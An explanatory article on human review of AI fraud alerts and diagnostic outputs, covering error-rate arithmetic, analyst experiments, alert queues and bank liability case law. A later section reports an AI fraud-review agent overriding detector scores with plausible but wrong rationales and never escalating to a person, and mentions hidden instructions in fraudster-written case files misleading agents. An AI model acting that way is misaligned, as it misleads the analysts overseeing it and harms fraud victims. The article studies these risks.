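# Human review of AI fraud alerts and diagnostic suggestions as a legal safeguard

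## What it means for a person to review an AI output

Banks and payment firms use software to flag transactions that look fraudulent, and hospitals use it to flag scans that may show disease. Many of them have a person review the software's output before it affects the customer or patient, an arrangement called a human in the loop. The reviewer is there to catch the software's mistakes, and so that someone can be held legally responsible when a mistake gets through.

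In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer tries to send £6,000 to an account she has never paid before. Her bank's fraud model compares the payment with her earlier ones and scores it 91 out of 100. The bank holds any payment that scores above 85, so an analyst receives a fraud alert. The analyst reads the account history, perhaps phones the customer, and then releases or blocks the payment. The money may be gone within minutes if he releases a fraudulent payment, but if he blocks an honest one, the customer may lose the flat she was putting a deposit on.

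Review of a diagnostic suggestion, an AI output that proposes a finding to a clinician, follows much the same steps. For example, software reads a chest CT scan, draws a box round a small shadow in the left lung, and gives it a 70% chance of being cancer. A radiologist compares the shadow with a scan from two years earlier and decides whether to follow it up. If she does, the patient has a needle put through the chest wall for what may turn out to be a scar, but if she dismisses it and the shadow is cancer, the tumour keeps growing.

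A false positive is a harmless case that the software flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains that the two are linked, because a system that catches more cancerous lesions will typically also flag more benign ones.

### Before, afterwards, or only a sample

In prospective review, a person checks each output before it takes effect, as the analyst and the radiologist do above. In retrospective review, the output takes effect immediately and a person checks it later. For example, the software might block a card in the evening and an analyst might check the block the next morning. Sampling review takes less work than either because a person checks only a fraction of the outputs, usually after they take effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal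 data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate.

A reviewer can prevent harm only if the review happens early enough. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) therefore concentrates on review while a system is operating, when an operator can step in before an output takes effect. A late review is adequate for a blocked card, which an analyst can unblock after a brief embarrassment for the customer, but it does little for a patient whose tumour has had a year to spread.

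Even prospective review leaves many cases unchecked if the reviewer sees only what the software flags. A payment that scores 40, too low to trigger an alert, goes through without an analyst looking at it, even if it is fraudulent. Under the EDPS checklist, samples should include both positive and negative outcomes, so that a person also reviews some unflagged cases.

An override is a reviewer's departure from the output. The agreement rate is the share of outputs that reviewers accept. It is easy to log but can easily be misread, because it does not measure accuracy. A reviewer who accepts 99 outputs in 100 may be working with excellent software or may have stopped checking the outputs. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, finds the same ambiguity in any system with almost no overrides. Planted errors can help distinguish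 the two cases. The checklist recommends regularly injecting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as over-reliance on automated recommendations, and experiments have measured it in doctors. It can affect diligent reviewers too. An operator may feel unqualified to contradict a system that works on specialised data, as the EDPS notes, or may fear the consequences of overriding an output that later proves correct. DLA Piper observes that a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have to justify the decision more fully than one who agrees. In a busy queue, that extra work can make the recommendation the decision in practice. Courts and regulators have therefore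 had to ask when a reviewer's involvement is meaningful. It is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result.

### Catching errors and answering for them

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to fill, from slowing a process down to preserving jobs. Banks and hospitals mostly expect reviewers to fill two of them. In the corrective role, the reviewer improves the result, often with knowledge that the software lacks. Their example is a doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a blood transfusion, when the software calculated the patient's risk as if the patient would accept one. In the accountability role, the reviewer is the person who can be held liable or blamed.

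The person who reviews an AI output is often expected both to catch errors and to take the blame for those that get through, as the last person who could have changed the outcome. But an analyst with a few seconds for each alert cannot catch much and can still be blamed. Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside finance and medicine. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes such outcomes as scapegoating and argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control.

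Legal responsibility for an AI output has to fall on a person or a company because software cannot bear it. The Law Commission of England and Wales explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company bear legal duties, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. A medical regulator cannot strike software off the register either. An injured patient or customer therefore has to pursue the reviewer, the reviewer's employer, the developer of the model, or the firm that built it into a product and sold it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if a second AI system does the check, a human reviewer must still verify that system, because accountability rests with a person.

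If no contract determines who pays, the claim will usually be for negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out what a claimant must prove at common law, the judge-made law that England and the United States share. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, meaning a duty to take reasonable care not to harm her. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonably careful professional would have taken in the same circumstances, which is the standard of care. The breach must have caused the loss, and the loss must have been foreseeable.

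Suppose a radiologist dismissed a shadow in the lung and it was cancer. The easy part of a legal claim against her would be showing that she owed the patient a duty of care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement is not binding, but it uses the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether she reads the scan with AI or with the naked eye.

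Breach is harder to prove, because a wrong reading is not always careless. The court would ask whether a careful radiologist might also have dismissed the shadow. It could also ask how she used the software. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* lists unsuitable models and a failure to validate outputs among the possible grounds of negligence. A radiologist might also be liable for not using an accurate, affordable tumour-finding tool, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026).

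The patient must also prove causation. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), this means showing on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that the careless act or omission caused the harm. If the cancer was already untreatable on the day of the scan, the claim may fail however careless the reading was. Even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, but a defendant who took every reasonable precaution has not breached their duty. In some cases, according to the Law Commission's paper, nobody may be liable.

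Human review also affects whom a patient can claim against. An employer is vicariously liable for the wrongs of its employees, so a hospital pays for a radiologist's careless use of AI even if its managers did nothing wrong. Mondaq reports the taskforce's view that nobody is vicariously liable for the AI itself. A careless reviewer therefore gives the patient a route to compensation that a fully automated system does not. If no reviewer was careless, the patient has to claim against whoever chose, tested or built the system. Liability without fault for defective products is of limited help, because English law currently applies it to AI only inside a physical product. Clyde & Co add that a hospital that does pay may try to recover the money from the developer under the purchase contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

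### When review lowers the error rate, and when it raises it

How well the reviewer does the corrective job depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and f the chance that the reviewer makes a right one wrong. People tend to forget f, but *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), warns that reviewers can introduce new errors.

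After review, the wrong results are the wrong outputs that the reviewer failed to correct, e(1 − c), plus the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)f:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this total is smaller than e. Taking e(1 − c) from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < ec, and solving for e gives

e > f / (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones. The break-even is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. Here is what that reviewer does to 10,000 outputs as the software improves:

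| AI error rate (e) | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 | about 2.4% |

When the software's error rate is 10%, the reviewer removes nearly half the errors, but at 1% the same reviewer, working just as well, more than doubles them. At 1%, there are few wrong outputs to correct and nearly 10,000 correct ones that the reviewer could wrongly change. However good the software becomes, the error rate after review cannot fall below f, the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes, which is 2% here.

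The overrides also become less accurate. At 10% the reviewer makes 780 changes, of which 600 are right. At 1% the reviewer makes 258 changes, of which only 60 are right. The agreement rate rises from about 92% to about 97%, so a manager who watched only that figure would miss the drop in accuracy.

The formula is also in tension with official advice. The EDPS checklist states that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its designers have dealt with the risk. Under the formula, review lowers the error rate most for these systems. Review is therefore useful only when the error rate is low enough to deploy the system but high enough for the reviewer to help, and the width of this range depends on c and f.

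Some models of review assume a perfect reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes that people label every case correctly when it works out which uncertain cases to send them. Reviewers then correct every wrong output (c = 100%) and never change a right one (f = 0), so the break-even, the AI error rate below which review adds more errors than it removes, is zero, and review can never raise the error rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every dispute had led to a change, the break-even would have been about 18.5%. However, the experts revised only 21% of ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% where it was right.

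A reviewer can also catch many errors without significantly improving accuracy. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers. A model reviewing its own answers detected errors at the highest rate of any arrangement, but accuracy did not improve significantly because the model also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. These rejections would have done more damage if the model asked to revise the answers had changed them, but in 15 of 18 such cases it returned the same correct answer.

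Weak reviewers can limit error correction as much as weak software does. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks of American food-assistance payments in which software flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. If the reviewers' rate drops to 60%, review of flagged cases alone brings 17 jurisdictions to the target. The number is the same if the software's rate drops to 60% instead.

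The worked example assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm, which is seldom true in medicine. Suppose a missed cancer does ten times the harm of a false alarm, and the radiologist rechecks scans that the software has called clear. Each correction now offsets ten spoiled results, and the break-even becomes f / (10c + f), about 0.3%, so review is worthwhile even when only 1% of the clear results are wrong. But if the same radiologist rechecks only the scans that the software has flagged, the results she spoils are true cancer findings. The break-even becomes 10f / (c + 10f), which is 25%, so her dismissals do more harm than good unless at least a quarter of the flags are false. The worked example also ignores the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates that a lookup takes 3 minutes and an escaped error causes 10 hours of work. A full check of a draft then takes 27 minutes,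 which saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

The other assumption is that c and f stay fixed as e falls, which is doubtful for c for several reasons. Human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and *Flow-by-Flow* uses this finding to argue that very accurate output can be harder to verify. Reviewers may also lose skill through lack of practice. World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may become less able to notice a strategic omission. Finally, reviewers may check less when they expect fewer errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer checked fewer lines when the stated error rate was lower. It fixed the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it, so its misses came from the lines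 it had skipped. A tired human analyst may behave differently from this AI reviewer.

A fall in c raises the break-even, but f may fall as well. A reviewer who has come to trust the software overrides it less often, and so corrects fewer wrong outputs (lower c) and makes fewer right ones wrong (lower f). If the reviewer never overrides the software, c and f are both zero and the error rate after review is e, the same as without review. A legal claim can still name the reviewer in that case.

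## Payment fraud analysts working with a risk score

Banks and retailers handle too many payments for a person to check each one, so software decides most of them alone and analysts see only the doubtful ones. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at a large online retailer in 2019. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, gave every purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approved purchases that scored below 500, which were 82.1% of the total, and declined those that scored above 617, which were 3.2%. Purchases between the two thresholds, in the review band, went to an analyst. The retailer's own rules also sent analysts some purchases from outside the band.

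The analyst saw the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and rough location, and the history of the card or account. She could approve the purchase, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who might contact the customer. This review was prospective, but it mostly covered purchases that scored within the review band. A purchase that scored 650 was usually refused without anyone looking at it.

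The retailer would eventually hear about the fraud it let through, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make. Honest purchases that it declined are much harder to count. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that a purchase may be found to be fraudulent only if it goes ahead, so the data seldom show whether a refusal was right. Undetected fraud among the approved payments is easier to look for. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) says that alert systems routinely send analysts some payments at random, whatever their score, to find kinds of fraud that the model misses.

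### Why most fraud alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. The analysts then receive

1,000 × 0.80 = 800 alerts on fraudulent payments

999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995 alerts on honest payments

The detector produces 5,795 alerts, of which about 14% are fraud. It seldom flags an honest payment, but most alerts are still false because there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one. An analyst who released every alert without reading it would be right about 86% of the time, but would let through all 800 frauds that the detector caught. She never sees the other 200 frauds because the detector doesn't flag them.

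Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) assume a median of six minutes to review an alert in *PixSim*, a simulator of Brazil's instant-payment system. At six minutes each, the 5,795 alerts take about 580 hours, and the analysts spend about 500 of those hours on honest payments.

A bank can shorten the queue by raising the alert threshold, but it then misses more fraud. The middle row of the table below repeats the example above. The other rows use made-up but plausible rates. At a high threshold, the bank catches 60% of fraud and flags 0.1% of honest payments, and at a low one it catches 90% and flags 2%.

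| Alert threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Total alerts | Share that are fraud | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 999 | 1,599 | 38% | 160 |
| Middle | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 | 14% | 580 |
| Low | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 | 4% | 2,088 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle flags 200 more frauds and takes about two hours of review per extra fraud. Lowering it from middle to low flags only 100 more and takes about 15 hours each. That much time may be justified to stop a £6,000 transfer, but not a £40 purchase.

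The upper threshold, above which the software declines a payment without review, depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the cost of approving a fraudulent purchase at three times its price, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. They put the cost of declining an honest purchase at 0.8 times its price, on the assumption that half of these customers would pay another way and only a tenth would stop shopping there. If p is the chance that a purchase is fraudulent, declining it is cheaper than approving it when

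0.8(1 − p) < 3p

which is true whenever p is above about 21%. Just above that point, nearly four in five of the customers whom the retailer turned away would be honest. The sum also leaves out whatever the refusal costs the customer. An analyst's time is worth most near this point, where a little more information can change which decision is cheaper.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

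*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the score helps the analyst. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past purchases from the retailer's review band, selected so that half were fraudulent. For 200 purchases the analysts saw only the transaction data, and for another 200 they also saw the score. For the remaining 900 they saw the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away. Three programs, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, supplied 300 explanations each.

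The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Their average time fell from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, and their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about the same as a coin toss. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, still below what the analysts achieved with the data alone.

Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, ran a new version with the same three analysts and purchases they had not seen before. They kept fraud at its actual rate in the review band, 15%, and let the analysts escalate. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. The researchers measured accuracy and the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, using the costs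 given above.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
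| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate, but it had no significant effect on lost revenue. With the score, they declined fewer legitimate purchases but missed as much fraud as without it, and missed fraud costs more. Much of the gain in speed also depends on the researchers' assumption that each escalation adds ten minutes. The score cut escalations from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase.

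The explanations did not significantly improve any measure of performance, and real explanations did no better than random ones. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. But the explanations made the analysts more confident. The analysts were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone, 24% with the score and 36% with LIME. A bank that asked its analysts whether the explanations helped would therefore get a misleading answer.

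The results of the two experiments probably differ mainly because the share of fraud differed. In 2021 half the purchases were fraudulent, but the analysts were used to a band where far fewer were. They approved roughly three-quarters of the purchases, which guarantees many mistakes when half are fraudulent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it gives equal weight to approving a fraud and declining a legitimate purchase. At 15% fraud, approving everything would be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. LIME gave the highest accuracy in 2022 but also the largest loss of revenue, though the loss was not significantly different from that with the score alone.

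The two experiments' results on explanations differ less than the later paper suggests. In it, Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The results differ more on the score itself, which lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other.

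Review saved the retailer money. If all purchases had cost the same, approving every purchase in the band would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, compared with 8.9% when the analysts had the score. But even with the score, the analysts caught only about half the fraud that reached them, and 58 of every 100 purchases they declined were honest.

Three analysts at one retailer are a small sample to generalise from, although they were all the analysts the partner organisation had for this work. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than live work because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available. The analysts explained that managers often change the goal in live work, and that the expected speed of review may differ on Black Friday. An experiment with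 a steady workload may therefore overstate how carefully analysts review on the busiest days.

### Newer studies of analysts

Both experiments predate the language models that now write explanations in sentences, and recent research has done little to update them. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported the time or cost of a single decision, and only three had any evidence from reviewers or users. One of the three is Shuster and colleagues' paper on their system. In its current version, language models rated the evidence because the team had no fraud expert.

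Results from neighbouring fields are more encouraging. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people reviewed alerts about possible network intrusions. Their accuracy was 65.4% unaided and 86.5% when the software pointed them to the relevant features. They recognised none of the false alarms unaided and only 53.8% with this help. A second version of the guidance did not improve overall accuracy.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a trial with 14 analysts at Chinese securities regulators, looking for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Analysts given AI-written evidence reports found 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1% faster, with no significant change in false positives. They particularly valued evidence on each claim, which a list of six features does not provide. The trial was small, though. Reportedly,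 92.9% of the analysts who received the reports found them useful, which is odd because that is 13 out of 14, and only some of the 14 should have received them.

### Dividing alerts among too few analysts

Setting a review band assumes an analyst will be free when an alert arrives. Researchers call the problem of dividing cases between software and people "learning to defer." The simplest methods send each case to whoever is most likely to get it right, which fails when that person is busy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* gives the example of a fraud analyst who is better than her colleagues at everything. She should take only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to make mistakes.

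Suppose one fraud analyst gets 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones right, while a colleague gets 94% and 55%. There are 100 cases of each kind, and each analyst has time for 100. If the first analyst takes the easy cases, the pair gets 95 + 55 = 150 right. If she takes the hard ones, they get 80 + 94 = 174 right with no extra work.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents a method in which a model raises alerts and an algorithm shares them among analysts according to their likely errors, their individual workload limits and the relative cost of each kind of mistake. The tests used simulated analysts. In *FiFAR*, Alves (2023) also used simulation, building a dataset for such research with decisions from 50 artificial analysts because human decisions are expensive to collect. Tests with simulated analysts can show whether an algorithm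 respects workload limits, but they are less useful for predicting what a real analyst does after a month of only hard cases.

Human review also depends on the state of the analysts' queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), on language models that can pass cases to busy experts, treats the penalty for passing on a case as varying with the state of the queue. On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulator, a payment that no analyst has reviewed by then goes through, so a long queue can let fraud through. Victims seldom get the money back. In 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned about 9% of the value in accepted claims.

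The simulated team has six analysts. When they spread their hours evenly over the day and night, 52% of alerts expired before anyone reached them. When they worked the same number of hours but followed the daily pattern of payments, only 2% expired. Suspicious payments go through when their alerts expire, so under the even schedule more than half went through without review, even though the process formally included a human reviewer.

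Staffing also affects which rule works best. With six analysts, a fixed alert threshold combined with automatic blocking of the highest scores did better than a rule that raised the threshold as the queue grew. With three analysts, that advantage disappeared. The queue-based rule can treat identical payments differently, because a payment that would be held for review in a quiet hour can be released in a busy one.

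These results depend on the analysts' accuracy, which Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume. Their simulated analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, in which a thief controls the account, but only 55% of scams in which the fraudster persuades the victim to pay. They also wrongly refuse 3% of the honest payments that trigger alerts. The retailer's analysts wrongly declined 12% of honest purchases even with the score, so the simulation may underestimate how much review harms honest customers.

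### When an AI agent investigates first

Some firms now use an AI agent to review alerts first. The agent is a language model that can retrieve records and run searches before it reaches a conclusion. Shuster and colleagues built one for card fraud. One part of the system plans the next step, another writes code to pull the relevant transactions and draw charts, and a third reads the charts. For example, if a purchase was made 500 miles from the cardholder's home, the system may map the past week's purchases to check whether the cardholder was travelling. When the evidence seems sufficient, the system writes a report for the analyst.

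In tests on two synthetic datasets with about 500,000 test transactions each, the system investigated the 1,500 transactions closest to the detector's threshold and replaced the detector's decisions with its own. The share of all fraud caught rose from 68.0% to 74.3% in one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% in the other, and false alarms fell.

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, got a less favourable result with an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a fixed set of four tools. The agent investigated 60 doubtful cases from another synthetic dataset, half of them fraudulent. It classified 39 correctly, compared with 43 for a simple cutoff on the detector's score, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent departed from the detector in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, often with a coherent written rationale. It could have escalated any case to a person but never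 did.

In one case, somebody withdrew 411,566.70 in the dataset's currency through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The detector put the chance of fraud at 67.7%. The agent mentioned the score and the nine senders in its report but concluded that the withdrawal was legitimate because it resembled a known legitimate transaction more closely than a known fraudulent one. The withdrawal was fraudulent, but a person who checked each statement in the report against the records would have found nothing false. To catch the mistake, she would have had to weigh the evidence again herself.

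Sharma then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent contradicted a fairly decisive score. It selected two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But 19 other wrong verdicts would have gone unreviewed, and Sharma had devised the rule after seeing the results.

Vendors report that AI agents for reviewing alerts save analysts a lot of time. FinTech Global, a trade news site, described WorkFusion's agent "Isaac" in February 2026. Isaac gathers data on each alert, writes a report recommending an action and sends it to an investigator. It also automates clear-cut reviews and escalates ambiguous ones. At an unnamed financial institution, analysts reportedly spent over 70% less time on manual research and handled two to three times as many cases. These are a vendor's claims, and the article gives no error rates. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology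 company assessed AI drafts of reports on suspected money laundering. They estimated that the drafts saved 61% of their time and that the narratives were 70% complete, so they still had to notice what was missing. This evaluation also came from the system's own developers.

If an alert used to take six minutes, handling two to three times as many leaves two or three minutes for each. That is enough time for an analyst to read a report and judge whether it makes sense, but Sharma's cases show that a wrong verdict can make sense too. The analyst may also not see everything the agent found. Shuster and colleagues' system writes a full account of its investigation, then cuts it down to the evidence it rates as most important. The analyst gets the short version, while the language models that graded the quality of the evidence read the full account.

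Fraudsters may also be able to influence the report, because case files can contain text they wrote. Gabani warns that hidden instructions in such text could mislead the agent. In a large public competition that Gabani cites, such attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models tested, at rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. None of the surveyed work tested a complete fraud-review process against several kinds of attack at once. Gabani also says that evaluations of these agents should cover risks including automation bias.

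*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) studied analysts who look for crimes by the same offender and found that they frequently compared the AI's suggestions with the results of their traditional methods. A fraud analyst who wanted a similar independent check would have to go back to the transaction records and repeat much of the research the agent had done for her.

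## Banks in court over missed and mistaken fraud warnings

When an analyst accepts a misleading report from an AI agent and releases a fraudulent payment, the bank is responsible. The customer's contract is with the bank, and money-laundering law also puts most of its duties on the bank. Courts have mainly asked what the bank knew and what it did next, regardless of whether a cashier, an analyst or a program raised the warning.

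In English law and the systems descended from it, a bank must ordinarily carry out its customer's instructions promptly. The main exception is the Quincecare duty, named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*. A company can give instructions only through people, such as its directors. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that one of them is using an instruction to steal from the company, it must make inquiries before it pays.

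### Twenty-six payments to four officers

The leading recent case on what a bank should notice is *PT Asuransi Tugu v Citibank*, which the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal decided in February 2023. Tugu, an Indonesian insurer, had an account at Citibank's Hong Kong branch. According to Conventus Law, any two of the three officers who opened the account could operate it. Between 1994 and 1998, two of them instructed Citibank to make 26 transfers, totalling US$51.64 million, to four of the company's officers. They then told the bank to close the empty account.

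All 26 instructions carried the required signatures, so a signature check would have passed them, but the pattern of transfers was a warning sign. Clifford Chance's *The Case of Fraudulent Payment Instructions* (2023) describes how large sums, supposedly dividends, arrived from Tugu's subsidiaries and soon left for the officers' personal accounts. HFW's *Fraudulent Bank Transactions* (2023) adds that the transfers had no apparent connection with Tugu's business. The trial judge found that a reasonable banker would have seen the pattern by the third transfer. Neither he nor the Court of Appeal found that Citibank had been dishonest or reckless.

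MinterEllison's *Liability of Hong Kong banks acting on dishonest payment instructions* (2023) reports that the lower courts disagreed about whether Citibank had made any inquiries. The trial judge thought it had made none. The Court of Appeal thought it had questioned only the signatories, who were giving the dishonest instructions. Citibank should have contacted directors who neither ran the fraud nor profited from it.

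Clifford Chance, which acted for Citibank, objects that independent directors may not know about particular transactions and that contacting them could breach confidentiality. That objection is fair for supplier invoices, but these transfers averaged about US$2 million each. A director could say whether the company meant to pay its own officers that much without knowing the account well.

In the final appeal, Lord Sumption said that a bank has no general duty to investigate whether a signatory has authority. Whether it must ask depends first on what it actually knows, or would know if it understood the information it already holds. If those facts point to wrongdoing unless there is some special explanation, the bank must get that explanation before it pays.

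Tugu had lost in the lower courts because it sued in 2007, more than six years after the account closed. The Court of Final Appeal reversed those rulings. It held that the officers had no authority to make the payments or close the account, so Citibank still owed Tugu the money as a debt. The six-year limit for suing therefore began only when Tugu demanded the money in October 2006. Citibank had to restore all but the first two payments.

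Treating the claim as a debt also made it more expensive for the bank. The lower courts had put half the blame on Tugu, which admitted that it should have discovered the fraud by 1995, early enough to avoid 72% of the loss. Tugu's share of the blame would have halved any damages for the bank's carelessness, but a customer's carelessness is no defence to a debt.

### When the customer gives the instruction herself

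Five months later, in the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), a customer tried to apply the Quincecare duty to a different kind of fraud. In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates that the couple believed were safe. Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023) notes that a police officer had visited them at home and warned them they were being defrauded.

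The couple went to a Barclays branch to arrange each of the two payments. Before each transfer, a bank employee phoned Mrs Philipp to check that she wanted to go ahead, and both times she said yes. Her husband had falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before.

A person reviewed both payments before they took effect, but the review stopped neither. The employee questioned someone the criminals had already deceived, just as Citibank had questioned the signatories. The calls helped Barclays in court because they left no doubt that Mrs Philipp had authorised the payments.

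The Supreme Court held unanimously that Barclays had no duty to refuse Mrs Philipp's payments. It reasoned that the Quincecare duty exists because a director's authority to give instructions does not include authority to defraud the company. When the customer gives the instruction herself, her authority is not in doubt. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the bank must pay, and refusing would breach its duty. A bank could therefore be required to stop a company director's payment after a fraud alert, but to make an individual customer's payment after an equally alarming one. The court let Mrs Philipp pursue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money.

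The court left it to regulators, government and Parliament to decide whether victims or banks should bear such losses. Parliament had just legislated for mandatory reimbursement in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The scheme began on 7 October 2024 and covers up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms normally paying half each. A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud, or one who was grossly negligent and not vulnerable. Because the scheme excludes international payments, it would not have helped Mrs Philipp. Even if her payments had stayed in the UK, the cap would have limited her reimbursement to about 12% of her loss.

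The scheme makes review more valuable to the bank. Suppose an analyst's six minutes on an alert cost £3, and she stops 55% of scams, the rate that Zeimarani and colleagues assumed in their simulation. For a £6,000 payment, the sending bank's half of the refund is £3,000. If p is the chance that the payment is a scam, review saves the bank money when

0.55 × p × £3,000 > £3

which is true whenever p is above about 0.2%. Before the scheme, a bank that had not joined the industry's voluntary refund code could often leave the whole loss with the customer. The sum does leave out the honest customers whose payments she delays or blocks.

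Since late October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days after receiving the instruction if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. An analyst can use that time to find evidence that does not depend on what the customer says about the payment.

### Whether an unread alert counts as knowledge

Lord Sumption's test depends on what the bank knows, but no employee has looked at much of the information that a bank's software now holds about a payment. Bird & Bird's *Quincecare Duty in the Age of Automated Screening* describes this as uncharted territory in Hong Kong. The article suggests that courts there might measure a bank against its regulator's guidance, or look at how it tests its systems, trains its staff and escalates alerts. Clifford Chance raise a similar doubt about online payments that no employee handles.

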